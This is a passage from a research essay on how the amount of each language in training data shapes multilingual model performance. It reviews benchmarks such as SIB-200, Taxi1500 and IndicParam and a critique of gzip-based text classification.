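Russian was probably not among them. When Almazrouei and colleagues tried out multilingual mixes on small models, they restricted themselves to languages in the Latin alphabet with at least 10 billion usable tokens. Their list of 16 includes neither Russian nor Turkish. (It does include Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, so the restriction was not airtight.)

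### From shares to amounts

Meta pretrained Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens. If all documents were equally long, Russian's 0.13% share would be 2.6 billion tokens, and the 0.005% cut-off would be 100 million. Turkish could have had tens of millions of tokens and still been left off the list. For comparison, all the Ottoman articles in the periodicals study contain about 1.8 million words.

These figures are rough. Documents vary in length, and Llama-2's tokenizer splits Russian text into more tokens than English text with the same number of words. Meta also repeated the sources it considered most factual, and the percentages may not count the repeats.

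Still, amounts are a better basis for comparing models than shares, because a model improves at a language by predicting text in it. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had nearly the same share of Russian in its training data as Llama-2, 0.11% by OpenAI's count. But OpenAI trained it on only 300 billion tokens, so about 330 million of them were Russian, an eighth of Llama-2's amount.

A language's share of the training data may matter too, because all the languages in a model use the same weights. Every English document changes weights that Russian also uses, so if English takes up 90% of the training, it might crowd out the other languages.

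*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 1.1 or 3 billion weights from scratch on text in 30 languages. In one series, every model was trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so adding English left less text in the other languages. The models' loss in those languages, a measure of how badly they predict new text, stayed about level until English reached roughly 40% of the tokens, then rose.

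In the other series, the researchers trained every model on the same 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English to bring the total to as much as 225 billion. Loss in the other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data. Models in the first series had done worse in those languages because they were trained on less text in them.

This is good evidence that the amount of data in a language matters more than its share of the training data, up to a point. An average language in the second series had about 3 billion tokens, close to the amount of Russian in Llama-2's training data. But English made up at most 60% of the data in that series, compared with about 90% for Llama-2, and the study included no mix in which all the other languages together made up 2%. Llama-2 also has more than twice as many weights as the largest of these models, so it should have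 had more capacity for its languages.

### More languages and related languages

Many researchers have expected each added language to make a model slightly worse at the others, an effect they call the "curse of multilinguality". Foroutan and colleagues tested this by training models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. English made up 40% of the tokens, and the rest came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 most common other languages in FineWeb2, depending on the model.

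The number of languages made almost no difference when each kept its natural share. The loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss in the languages already included stayed stable. When the researchers gave small languages more than their natural share, the loss in the others rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute this to the poor quality of the text in the smallest languages and the limited capacity of the models. Adelani and colleagues explained Glot-500's low scores similarly.

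In a part of the study that bears more directly on Ottoman, Foroutan and colleagues trained models on small sets of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, and added a large amount of either English or Russian to see which helped the small languages more. English and Russian were about equally useful until the added language made up half of the data. From 60% up, when very little text was left for the small languages, Russian was slightly better. Combining both worked best.

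A language with hardly any text benefits from a large relative, and English is a surprisingly good substitute until text in that language gets very scarce. Ottoman's large relatives are Turkish, Arabic and Persian. Llama-2's training data had plenty of English but almost nothing in those three languages.

Scaling laws predict a model's performance in English from its number of weights and training tokens. Similar formulas for other languages would be useful. According to Foroutan and colleagues, earlier work proposed the best proportions of languages for a multilingual mix, but covered only 23 languages and models with 85 million weights. That work is too far from Llama-2 to show how much 2.6 billion tokens of Russian improved its performance in Russian.

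### Does the extra Russian explain the Russian results?

Gokceoglu and colleagues put Llama-2's success in Russian down to its pretraining data. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Llama-2 saw much more Russian than Falcon.
2. Llama-2 did better than Falcon on the Russian tasks.
3. Nothing else about the two models would have produced the same gap.
4. So the difference in coverage explains the gap.

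Llama-2 was very likely trained on more Russian than Falcon-7b. If 0.006% of the 1,185 billion tokens of English web pages in Falcon-7b's training data were Russian, that is about 70 million tokens, and Llama-2 had about 37 times as many. Falcon's books or conversations may also have included some Russian, but it would have taken a great deal to close the gap.

Llama-2 outscored Falcon on all seven tasks, with a median lead of 16 points in weighted mAP. The test sets were small, and the lead on literary genre was barely over one point, but a lead on every task is hard to attribute to chance.

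The weak link is the claim that nothing else could be responsible, because the models differ in several ways:

- **Vocabulary.** Falcon's tokeniser has 65,024 entries and Llama-2's has 32,000, so on size alone Falcon should have had the advantage. What counts for Russian is how many entries are Russian, and the makers of a tokeniser choose entries by how often they occur in a sample of text. *Data Mixture Inference* works backwards from the finished vocabulary to that sample, and found that Llama's consisted almost entirely of code and the 20 Wikipedia languages. A tokeniser that suits Russian better is therefore itself a result of the language mix, though a different one from having seen more Russian in pretraining.
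- **Corpus size.** Llama-2 had 2 trillion tokens and Falcon-7b had 1.5 trillion. A third more text is a small advantage next to 37 times as much Russian.
- **Architecture.** Falcon-7b saves memory by having the 71 parallel units that compute attention share some of their calculations. Llama-2-7b does not do this. Almazrouei and colleagues measured the cost of Falcon's design on models with a billion weights, and their average accuracy on a set of English tasks fell from 57.8% to 56.6%. It would be strange if the same design cost 16 points in Russian.
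- **General quality.** Llama-2-7b is simply the better model in English. In tests by Touvron and colleagues, it beat Falcon-7b in every group of benchmarks, with 61.3 against 36.0 on reading comprehension and 45.3 against 26.2 on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. Both models had seen over a trillion tokens of English, so a shortage of text cannot be the reason.

The most serious alternative explanation is that Llama-2 is a better model in general, and the Ottoman tasks partly test this. If Llama-2 were just better at learning to classify texts, it should have beaten Falcon in Ottoman too, but its median lead there was only 0.7 points. But a better model may need some grasp of a language before its other strengths show, so this result does not rule out the explanation.

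mBERT makes a stronger case for coverage. It is far smaller than Falcon, and the team trained only its final layer, but Google had pretrained it on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, including Russian. It beat Falcon on five of the seven Russian tasks. General quality can hardly be the reason for that, and neither can corpus size.

Coverage of Russian in the training data is therefore the most plausible main cause of Falcon's poor Russian scores, though Llama-2's general superiority probably widened the gap between the two models. Measuring how much each contributed would require pretraining two copies of the same model that differ only in how much Russian they are trained on.

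### Corpus size and performance across many languages

Comparing two models on one language gives limited evidence. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) compares many more languages, using models that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In one test item, an English sentence describes a doctor who believes that a treatment works, and a program changes it so that the doctor does not believe this. The model gets both versions and a translation of the original into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. It passes if the translation's embedding is closer to the original's than to the altered version's. Guessing would be right half the time.

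The researchers compared the amount of text in each language in CC-100, a web corpus used to pretrain some of these models or their predecessors, with the models' average score in that language. The rank correlation was 0.766 on one set of translations and 0.733 on another. A value of 1 would mean that languages with more text always had higher scores, and 0 would mean no connection.

The relationship is strong, but it is limited evidence about pretraining. CC-100 only approximates the text that most of the models had processed. For one model whose makers published the amounts of text used in pretraining and fine-tuning, the scores correlated more closely with the fine-tuning amounts. Languages whose words the tokeniser broke into more pieces also scored lower, and these tend to be the languages with little text, so a correlation can't separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of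 having little text.

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) reports how Llama-2-7b did on Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers per question. The model got 48% right in English and an average of 30% in the other languages, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model of about the same size, got 88% in English and 57% in the others.

### What newer models have seen

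Most developers of newer models do not disclose the mix of languages in their training data. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens with no prompt, then used fastText to identify the language of each text. A model that produces Russian in 0.4% of these texts was probably trained on data with roughly that share of Russian.

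The method was tested on Llama-2 by comparing its ranking of languages with Meta's. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for two identical rankings, was 0.77 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.80 for the one with 13 billion. For three other models with public corpora, it was between 0.61 and 0.71. These results support the estimated order of the languages more than the exact percentages, especially the small ones.

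| | English | Chinese | Russian | Outside the web's top ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 7.5% |

Llama 3.1's training data appears to have about the same share of English as Llama-2's, but the amounts of text are very different. Takase and Honda put Llama 3.1's Japanese at 1.8% of the corpus, or 274 billion tokens, which implies a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Its 0.4% of Russian would then be about 60 billion tokens, more than 20 times what Llama-2 had. Turkish, Arabic and Persian are all in the last column, so Gemma 3 was probably trained on a good deal more of them than Qwen 3 was, if the two corpora were of similar size.

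Some developers now build on public multilingual collections, so outsiders don't have to guess what the models were trained on. The Apertus team started from FineWeb2 and kept either the best 10% or the best 33% of the documents in each of 20 large languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Persian. That leaves between 9 and 29 million documents for Turkish.

The benefit of extra text depends on the task. Takase and Honda compared Japanese scores with training computation, measured as the number of weights times the number of tokens. Scores on maths and academic questions translated from English rose with total computation, regardless of the language of the training text. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used on Japanese text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The trend lines explain only 60% and 57% of the variation,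 respectively, and the study covers only one language. But recognising an Ottoman literary movement is probably more like answering a question about Japanese culture than doing translated arithmetic. If so, more English text would help much less than more Ottoman text.

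## Topic classification in 205 languages

The Ottoman and Russian periodicals differed in length, number and subject as well as in language, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of coverage. SIB-200, a topic test that Adelani and colleagues released in 2023, avoids most of these differences by using the same 1,004 sentences, with the same labels, in 205 languages and dialects. If a classifier does well in one language and badly in another, the number and subjects of its examples don't explain the difference.

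### Building the test

SIB-200 takes its sentences from Flores-200, a test for translation software. The makers of Flores-200 collected English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, and professional translators put them into about 200 languages. Four of SIB-200's co-authors, all native English speakers, labelled 2,009 of the English sentences by topic. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, a sentence about the heart pumping blood got two votes for science and two for health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts.

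To make the task easier, the team then dropped sentences without a clear topic, topics with few sentences, and the topic "nature", which overlapped with science and geography. It also merged science with technology. That left seven topics: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography. The label given to each English sentence also applies to its translations. Of the 1,004 sentences, 701 are for training, 99 for choosing settings and 204 for testing.

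The clean-up raised XLM-R's English score after fine-tuning from 82% on the original fourteen topics to about 92% on the seven. Vague labels therefore do not explain a score of 50% in another language. But the test set has only 204 sentences, so a score of 60% in a single language has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

Adelani and colleagues compared four approaches. The simplest was a small neural network that they trained from scratch on n-grams, meaning single words and runs of two or three words. This is close to a bag of words, but the runs preserve a little word order. They also fine-tuned two encoders, XLM-R and Glot-500, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing an answer. All three models learned from the 701 training sentences in the language of the test.

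The other two approaches used no labels in the test language: cross-lingual transfer from English with XLM-R, and zero-shot prompting of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Results by language family

The scores below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the languages in each family. Bold marks the best classifier in each row.

| Family (number of languages) | N-gram network | Glot-500 | XLM-R | XLM-R, English labels only | GPT-4, no labels |
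|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 82.8 | **92.1** | – | 76.6 |
| Dravidian (4) | 64.7 | 76.1 | **87.9** | 87.8 | 69.6 |
| Indo-European (79) | 62.3 | 72.4 | **86.2** | 82.4 | 66.6 |
| Turkic (11) | 64.8 | 74.2 | **85.1** | 80.2 | 59.2 |
| Sino-Tibetan (9) | **68.8** | 66.2 | 65.4 | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Atlantic-Congo (34) | **61.3** | 49.6 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 29.2 |
| Nilotic (5) | **58.6** | 35.0 | 53.7 | 34.8 | 10.1 |
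| Mande (2) | **57.4** | 36.1 | 48.7 | 32.5 | 13.3 |

The n-gram network scores around 60% almost everywhere. It is trained from scratch, so it has no built-in advantage in English over Dinka. XLM-R scores 92.1% in English but 53.7% on the Nilotic languages of East Africa and the Sahel, which include Dinka and Luo. It scores lower than the n-gram network in the last four families in the table and in Aymara. In Kinyarwanda, XLM-R scores 48.0% and the n-gram network 68.8%.

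Word counts also beat the large models on most of the Ottoman tasks, but the number of labels, the long articles or the 4-bit weights could have caused that. None of those can explain the SIB-200 result, because SIB-200 has the same labels and sentences in every language and Adelani and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning. Poor coverage is the most plausible cause, though part of its effect probably comes through the tokeniser.

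Labels in the test language matter most when the model's pretraining data covers that language poorly. XLM-R does as well on Dravidian languages with only English labels as with labels in the test language, but on Nilotic languages it scores 19 points lower with only English labels. The choice of well-covered language for the labels makes little difference, since the average scores across all families for English, French, Chinese and Arabic are within half a point of each other.

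### Scores below chance

GPT-4 scored 10.1% on the Nilotic languages, below the 14% expected from random guessing. Always answering "geography", the rarest topic, would score 8%.

GPT-4 did much worse than that in some languages, scoring 6.6% in Aymara, 1.2% in Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) and 0% in Santali, which has several million speakers in India. If it had picked one of the seven topics at random for each of the 204 Santali sentences, its chance of getting every one wrong would have been about two in a hundred trillion. GPT-4 must have hardly ever answered with one of the seven topics, because even if it misunderstood Santali, some of its guesses would have been right by accident.

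The prompt may have contributed to this. It asked in English whether the sentence was a piece of news about a list of subjects, so GPT-4 could have answered "no". GPT-4 may also have replied that it did not recognise the language. Adelani and colleagues do not break down the answers, so both explanations are speculation. GPT-3.5, an older and usually weaker model, beat GPT-4 by more than ten points in five languages, including Nuer, Kabiyè and Ayacucho Quechua, possibly because it guessed more often.

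GPT-4 scored below 25% in about 40 of the 205 languages. Differences between scores this low mostly reflect how often it gave a valid answer, so they are poor evidence of how much it understood. For a user, though, a refusal is no more useful than a wrong label.

GPT-4's English score of 76.6% is also 15 points below XLM-R's, although GPT-4 is much better at English in general. Adelani and colleagues point out that it is hard to describe all the criteria for each topic in a prompt, while 701 labelled examples convey them indirectly. About 15 points of GPT-4's shortfall in other languages may therefore be unrelated to how well its training data covers those languages.

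### Seen and unseen languages and scripts

Adelani and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups, according to what XLM-R and Glot-500 had met in pretraining:

1. XLM-R had seen both the language and its script.
2. XLM-R had seen the script but not the language.
3. XLM-R had not seen the script, but Glot-500 had seen the language.
4. Neither model had seen the script.

In the first group, XLM-R beat both Glot-500 and the n-gram network in every language. Results in the second group varied much more. XLM-R was not trained on any of the languages below except Persian.

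| Language | XLM-R had seen | N-gram network | XLM-R | XLM-R, English labels only | GPT-4, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | language and script | 65.7 | **91.0** | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| Faroese | script only | 71.5 | **85.3** | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| Venetian | script only | 52.6 | **84.3** | 79.3 | 59.4 |
| Tajik | script only | **67.0** | 59.8 | 37.5 | 61.6 |
| Māori | script only | **61.2** | 53.9 | 32.4 | 60.0 |
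| Ewe | script only | **71.5** | 56.4 | 32.7 | 12.2 |
| Tibetan | neither | **72.1** | 25.0 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Santali | neither | **55.6** | 24.6 | 24.5 | 0.0 |

XLM-R does nearly as well in Faroese and Venetian as in the languages in its pretraining data. That data includes neither language, but it does include their close relatives, Icelandic and Italian. It includes no close relative of Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo.

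Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic, is the closest parallel to Ottoman in the test. XLM-R's training data included a lot of Persian in Arabic letters and a lot of Cyrillic text in Russian and other languages, but no Tajik. The model scores 31 points lower in Tajik than in Persian.

GPT-4 beat XLM-R in Tajik and Māori without any labels, though it failed in Ewe. OpenAI does not publish the mix of languages in GPT-4's pretraining data, but it probably included a fair amount of Tajik and Māori and very little Ewe. How hard a language is therefore depends largely on the model, so a list of "hard languages" drawn up for XLM-R is only partly valid for GPT-4.

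In scripts missing from its training data, XLM-R scored about 25%, the same as always answering "science/technology". It had learned only the most common label from fine-tuning. The n-gram network, trained on the same 701 sentences, scored 72% in Tibetan and 70% in N'Ko, a West African script for Mande languages. Glot-500 was the best model in only three of the 205 languages, although it should have done best in the third group, the languages found only in its training data and written in scripts new to XLM-R.

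### How much text XLM-R needed

A small amount of pretraining text was usually enough for XLM-R to classify topics accurately in a language. Adelani and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the size of its pretraining corpus in each language. Nearly all languages with at least 0.1 gigabytes of text scored above 80%, and scores levelled off beyond 1 gigabyte. In a Latin alphabet, 0.1 gigabytes is roughly 15 million words, about eight times as much as all the Ottoman articles in the periodicals study. Only four languages that XLM-R had seen scored below 80%: Oromo (62.0%), Xhosa (70.7%), Somali (78.7%) and Scottish Gaelic (79.9%).

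The threshold may be specific to XLM-R and to easy tasks. XLM-R's developers built it for 100 languages, so its tokeniser and training suited small languages better than an English-centred model's would. Falcon-7b was probably trained on around 70 million tokens of Russian (at least 0.1 gigabytes), but it still did badly on the Russian periodicals. Their texts were longer than SIB-200's, and the distinctions between their labels were finer than those between SIB-200's seven topics.

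A language with little text in XLM-R's corpus also had relatives among the other 99 languages. The curve therefore shows how much a little text helps when the model has also trained on a lot of text in related languages. A language without relatives in the corpus might need more text.

### Glot-500 and the Bible

Glot-500 scored lower than XLM-R in almost every language family, including ones where XLM-R had been trained on most of the languages. In Turkic, Glot-500 scored 74.2% and XLM-R 85.1%. If 0.1 gigabytes is enough, Glot-500 should have done well, since it was trained on 177 of the 205 languages. Glot-500 is a version of XLM-R trained further on text in about 500 languages. This extra training seems to have damaged the original's abilities, since Glot-500 scored 82.8% in English and even the small version of XLM-R scored 90.0%.

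If Adelani and colleagues are right that Glot-500 did badly because much of its corpus is religious, it should do better on a test made of religious text.

Taxi1500, which Ma and colleagues made from Bible verses, tests topic classification in 1,504 languages, each with at least 900 of the test's 1,077 verses. The verses cover six topics: recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence. Ten crowdworkers labelled each verse in English. The researchers fine-tuned several models on the English verses and tested them on the translations, using macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 250 languages that were only in Glot-500's training data, it scored at least 0.2 in 117, while XLM-R and mBERT each did so in fewer than 30. In 1,149 languages that were in none of the models' training data, Glot-500 was only slightly ahead.

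This fits the explanation that Glot-500 had learned religious language and little else. But its pretraining text may have included some of the same verses, which would inflate its scores.

Ma and colleagues also tested 20 languages more closely, ten that were in the models' pretraining data and ten that were missing from that of XLM-R and mBERT. When trained only on English labels, the small XLM-R averaged 0.45 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. When trained on 860 labeled verses in the test language, it averaged 0.54 and 0.45. Labels in the test language closed most of the gap between the two groups, as they did in SIB-200.

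Ma and colleagues' word-count baseline does extremely badly, which seems to contradict SIB-200. They conclude that the task requires a good representation of meaning, which a bag of words lacks. But the classifier was trained on English verses and then had to label verses in other languages, where it would recognise few words. Many of its scores are exactly 0.07, the average F1 a program gets by labelling every verse "recommendation", the most common topic. Such a program gets about 0.41 on that topic and zero on the other five. The large version of XLM-R scores 0.05 in many unseen languages, the score a program gets by always answering "description".

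The fair comparison would be with a word-count classifier trained on the 860 verses in each language, as in SIB-200. Ma and colleagues do not report one, so the Taxi1500 results do not show whether word counts beat encoders on Bible text.

### African languages with newer models

Prompted models have improved a lot since 2023. In *mSTEB*, Beyene, Verma and colleagues (2025) reran SIB-200 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights. Their prompt named the language, listed the seven topics and told the model to return only the category. Averaged over the 205 languages, the three models scored between 75.8% and 83.5%, up from 52.6% for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of that gain probably comes from the prompt, which makes invalid answers less likely.

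*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the averages by region. All three models scored between 85% and 88% in northern, western and southern Europe. In Africa, Gemma 3 scored 59.9%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 69% and 75%. Adelani and colleagues' n-gram network had averaged 60.6% on 56 African languages, so the two proprietary models are now well ahead of it in Africa as a whole, and Gemma 3 is about level with it. That is a respectable result for Gemma 3, which had no labelled examples.

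Africa's average also includes well-covered languages such as Afrikaans and several kinds of Arabic. Azime and colleagues found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, and they suspect that this shortage is part of the reason for the low scores.

The same report has results for 14 of the larger African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof, on a set of seven tasks called AfroBench-Lite. These are the topic-classification scores, with two harder tasks for comparison:

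| Model | Topics, English | Topics, African languages | Inference, English | Inference, African languages | Maths, English | Maths, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 67.5 | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.8 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 66.5 | 92.8 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 87.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 51.2 | 87.6 | 47.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores 5 points lower in the African languages than in English on topic classification, 21 points lower on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and more than 22 points lower on maths. A model can tell that a sentence is about sport from a few words it recognises, but it needs most of the words to follow an argument. Topic tests like SIB-200 therefore understate how much worse a model is in a poorly covered language.

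In the 2023 SIB-200 paper, GPT-4 averaged about 42% on the same 14 languages. The comparison with GPT-4.1's 84.8% is rough because the prompts differ and the sentences may too. SIB-200 has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences, or even its labels.

Smaller tests on SIB-200's topics gave similar results. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) used 75 of the sentences in Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy. Most models did somewhat worse in Piedmontese than in the three other languages tested, but could still do the task. EuroLLM, one of the smaller models, still often gave invalid answers, listing every label in French. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found that a model usually classified sentences in a language better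 if it represented them much like their English translations. Ministral-3 had its lowest score in Amharic.

### South Slavic languages

A model can work well in a language it does not officially support. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues tested models on parliamentary speeches in English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian. The models had to sort each speech into one of 22 policy topics and judge whether single sentences were positive, negative or neutral.

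Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.3, none of them South Slavic. Its macro F1 in South Slavic languages was only 0.07 lower than in English on topic classification and 0.05 lower on sentiment classification. For GPT-5, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.02. Qwen 3, which its developers trained on 119 languages, had larger gaps than Llama 3.3, at 0.10 and 0.07.

The result is weak evidence about languages like Ewe, because the South Slavic languages are fairly well covered. Slovenian was on Meta's list for Llama-2, and in SIB-200 GPT-4 did slightly better in Croatian than in English. A small drop also doesn't always mean that a model is good, since GPT-3.5 dropped only 0.03 on topic classification but was one of the weakest models overall.

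Fine-tuned encoders are still competitive with prompted models. Across all the study's tests, which also covered news and types of web page, versions of XLM-R with task-specific training ranked behind GPT-5 and GPT-4o and just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They beat most of the prompted models on topics and web-page types, where they could learn the annotators' categories from examples. They are also far faster, taking 0.02 seconds per speech compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. They can only output labels from a fixed set, whereas a distilled DeepSeek model invented labels for 8% of the news articles. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues keep most of their test sets off the public web, so memorised answers are less likely to have inflated these results than those on SIB-200.

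### Indian exam questions

Scores are much lower on a test that also requires knowledge. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collects 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages of India and Nepal from a national exam for prospective university teachers. It classes four of the languages as low-resource and seven as extremely low-resource. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

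In the extremely low-resource group, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2% and GPT-5 scored 45.1%. Most models with fewer than ten billion weights scored around 30%. In Santali, on which GPT-4 had scored zero in SIB-200, Gemini scored 52.9% and GPT-5 scored 40.4%, both clearly better than guessing. In Bodo, GPT-5 scored only 31.6%.

Coverage explains less of this than one might expect. FineWeb2 has 1.5 billion words of Marathi, which is classed as low-resource, and 0.6 million of Dogri, which is classed as extremely low-resource. Yet Gemini averaged 54.9% and GPT-5 44.9% in the low-resource group, almost the same as in the extremely low-resource group. Sanskrit explains part of this similarity. It counts as extremely low-resource, but scholars have written about it for centuries, and Gemini scored 72.4% in it. Without Sanskrit and a set of mixed Sanskrit and English questions, the extremely low-resource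 averages fall to about 54% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-5, which are about one point and four points below their low-resource averages.

Most of the questions test facts, many of them from literature and linguistics. Gemini averaged 69.8% on the questions about grammar and usage and 58% on the rest. Much of what the models lacked was therefore knowledge of the subject. Maheshwari and colleagues have no English version of the exam, so it is unknown how well GPT-5 would have done on the same questions in English, its best language.

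### The newest models tested

The most recent models with published results on low-resource languages are Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested them in 12 Southeast Asian languages. It classes Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource and the other eight, including Lao, Burmese and Ilocano, as low-resource. The test covers maths, science, reading comprehension, summarisation and translation, but not topic classification. It mostly uses the same items in each language, professionally translated.

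| Maths problems solved (%) | English | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

The best models have almost closed the gap on maths. The gap is larger on reading comprehension, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the low-resource group. GPT-5.6 Luna scores only 65.8 in that group, but much of the shortfall arises because it often paraphrases the answer when the prompt asks for the exact words of the passage, a formatting problem that also affects its English score.

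These eight "low-resource" languages are closer to the well-covered end of SIB-200. XLM-R had scored between 76% and 93% in all of them, far above its results in the Nilotic languages. Near-parity in Lao therefore does not make it likely in a Nilotic language such as Nuer.

Small models still perform badly even in these languages. Qwen 2.5 solves 93% of the maths problems in English but barely a third in the low-resource group, although the arithmetic is the same. Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better through English than in the language of the question, especially for the low-resource languages.

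## More tests against simple models: African news, Irish folktales and next-word prediction

*“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorted texts by topic with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. This method has no weights, whereas the n-gram network that beat XLM-R in Ewe and Tibetan had to learn its weights from 701 labelled sentences. The paper reported higher accuracy in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and Filipino than BERT, the English model from Google whose multilingual version is mBERT. People who checked the results found that most of the claim was wrong, but that plain word counts do beat BERT on some of the same texts.

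### Classifying texts by file size

gzip saves space by replacing a string of characters that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence. Two texts with many words in common therefore take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated texts of the same length. Jiang and colleagues turned this into a distance between two texts, the normalised compression distance:

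distance = (joint size − smaller size) / larger size

All sizes are in bytes after compression. The smaller and larger sizes come from compressing the two texts separately, and the joint size comes from compressing them joined together. The numerator is the joint size minus the smaller size, and the denominator corrects for length. The distance is close to 0 for two copies of the same text and close to 1 for two texts with nothing in common.

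Raschka (2023) reports that "hello world" takes 31 bytes when gzipped and "some text some text some text" takes 33. About 20 bytes of each is overhead that gzip adds to any file. The two strings joined take 43 bytes, so their distance is (43 − 31) / 33 = 0.36. "hello world" joined to itself takes 34 bytes, a distance of (34 − 31) / 31 = 0.10.

In a later blog post, *gzip+kNN*, Zhiying Jiang compares three sentences by topic. The first is about a company that has built a flying microrobot, the second about a tiny flying robot and the third about a swimming medal. The second and third each compress to 72 bytes on their own. The first and second together compress to 122 bytes, and the first and third to 130. The two robot sentences are closer because both contain "flying" and "robot".

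To classify a new article, Jiang and colleagues computed its distance to every labelled article and used the label of the two nearest. They tested this on five sets of texts that BERT's pretraining did not cover. Two were news collections from *KINNEWS and KIRNEWS* (Niyongabo, Qu and colleagues, 2020), which gathered 21,268 articles in Kinyarwanda and 4,612 in Kirundi, the language of Burundi, from Rwandan and Burundian websites and newspapers. The two languages are so closely related that speakers of one can understand the other. Two native speakers of each language labelled the articles by topic, such as politics, sport or health. The other sets were Swahili news, short Filipino texts about dengue fever, and Chinese news in Latin letters.

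gzip beat BERT on all five. With all the training data, it scored 89.1% in Kinyarwanda to BERT's 83.8%, and with only five labelled articles per topic, 45.8% to 24.0%. It also beat mBERT on every set, even though Google had pretrained mBERT on Swahili and Filipino.

### Ties and repeated texts

When the two neighbours had different labels, the team's code counted the tie as correct if either label was right. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer. Jiang and colleagues had mentioned it in an appendix and applied it to the two other nearest-neighbour methods they compared, but it didn't help BERT, which gives a single answer.

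Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores as if a coin toss had settled each tie. A coin gets half of the ties right on average, so the fair score is midway between the scores with all ties counted as right and all counted as wrong. In Kirundi, gzip's score fell from 90.5% to 80.7%. This drop implies that for almost 20% of the test articles, one neighbour had the right label and the other a wrong one. Opitz also tried using only the nearest neighbour, which rules out ties, and gzip then scored 83.5% in Kinyarwanda, 85.8% in Kirundi and 85.0% in Swahili. BERT scored higher in all three, though by only 0.3 points in Kinyarwanda.

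The Filipino result had a different problem. The training and test texts appeared to be identical, so the nearest neighbour of every test text was the text itself, and gzip scored almost 100%. In *Test data split maybe wrong?*, a discussion on the dataset's page, the maintainers confirmed a bug in the script that loads the data. The repaired test set has 500 texts instead of 4,015.

Ken Schutte, who reran the experiments for *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, found repeats in the African news as well. Of the 698 different articles in the Kirundi test set, 631 also occur in the training set. The same is true of 643 of 2,702 in Kinyarwanda, but only 34 of 7,338 in Swahili. Opitz used the same data and set only the Filipino scores apart, so the repeats also affect the corrected figures. A Kirundi score based on all the training data mostly measures how well a method recognises articles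 from that data.

### What a trained word-count classifier scored

Opitz replaced gzip's distance with a simpler one, the share of words in two texts that appear in only one of them, and got about the same accuracy. The word distance scored 82.5% in Kinyarwanda to gzip's 82.8%, and 83.4% in Swahili to gzip's 84.2%, so gzip was probably detecting little more than shared words. With 100 examples per category from a large set of English encyclopaedia texts, gzip took almost 16 hours to classify the test texts, while the word distance took about five minutes.

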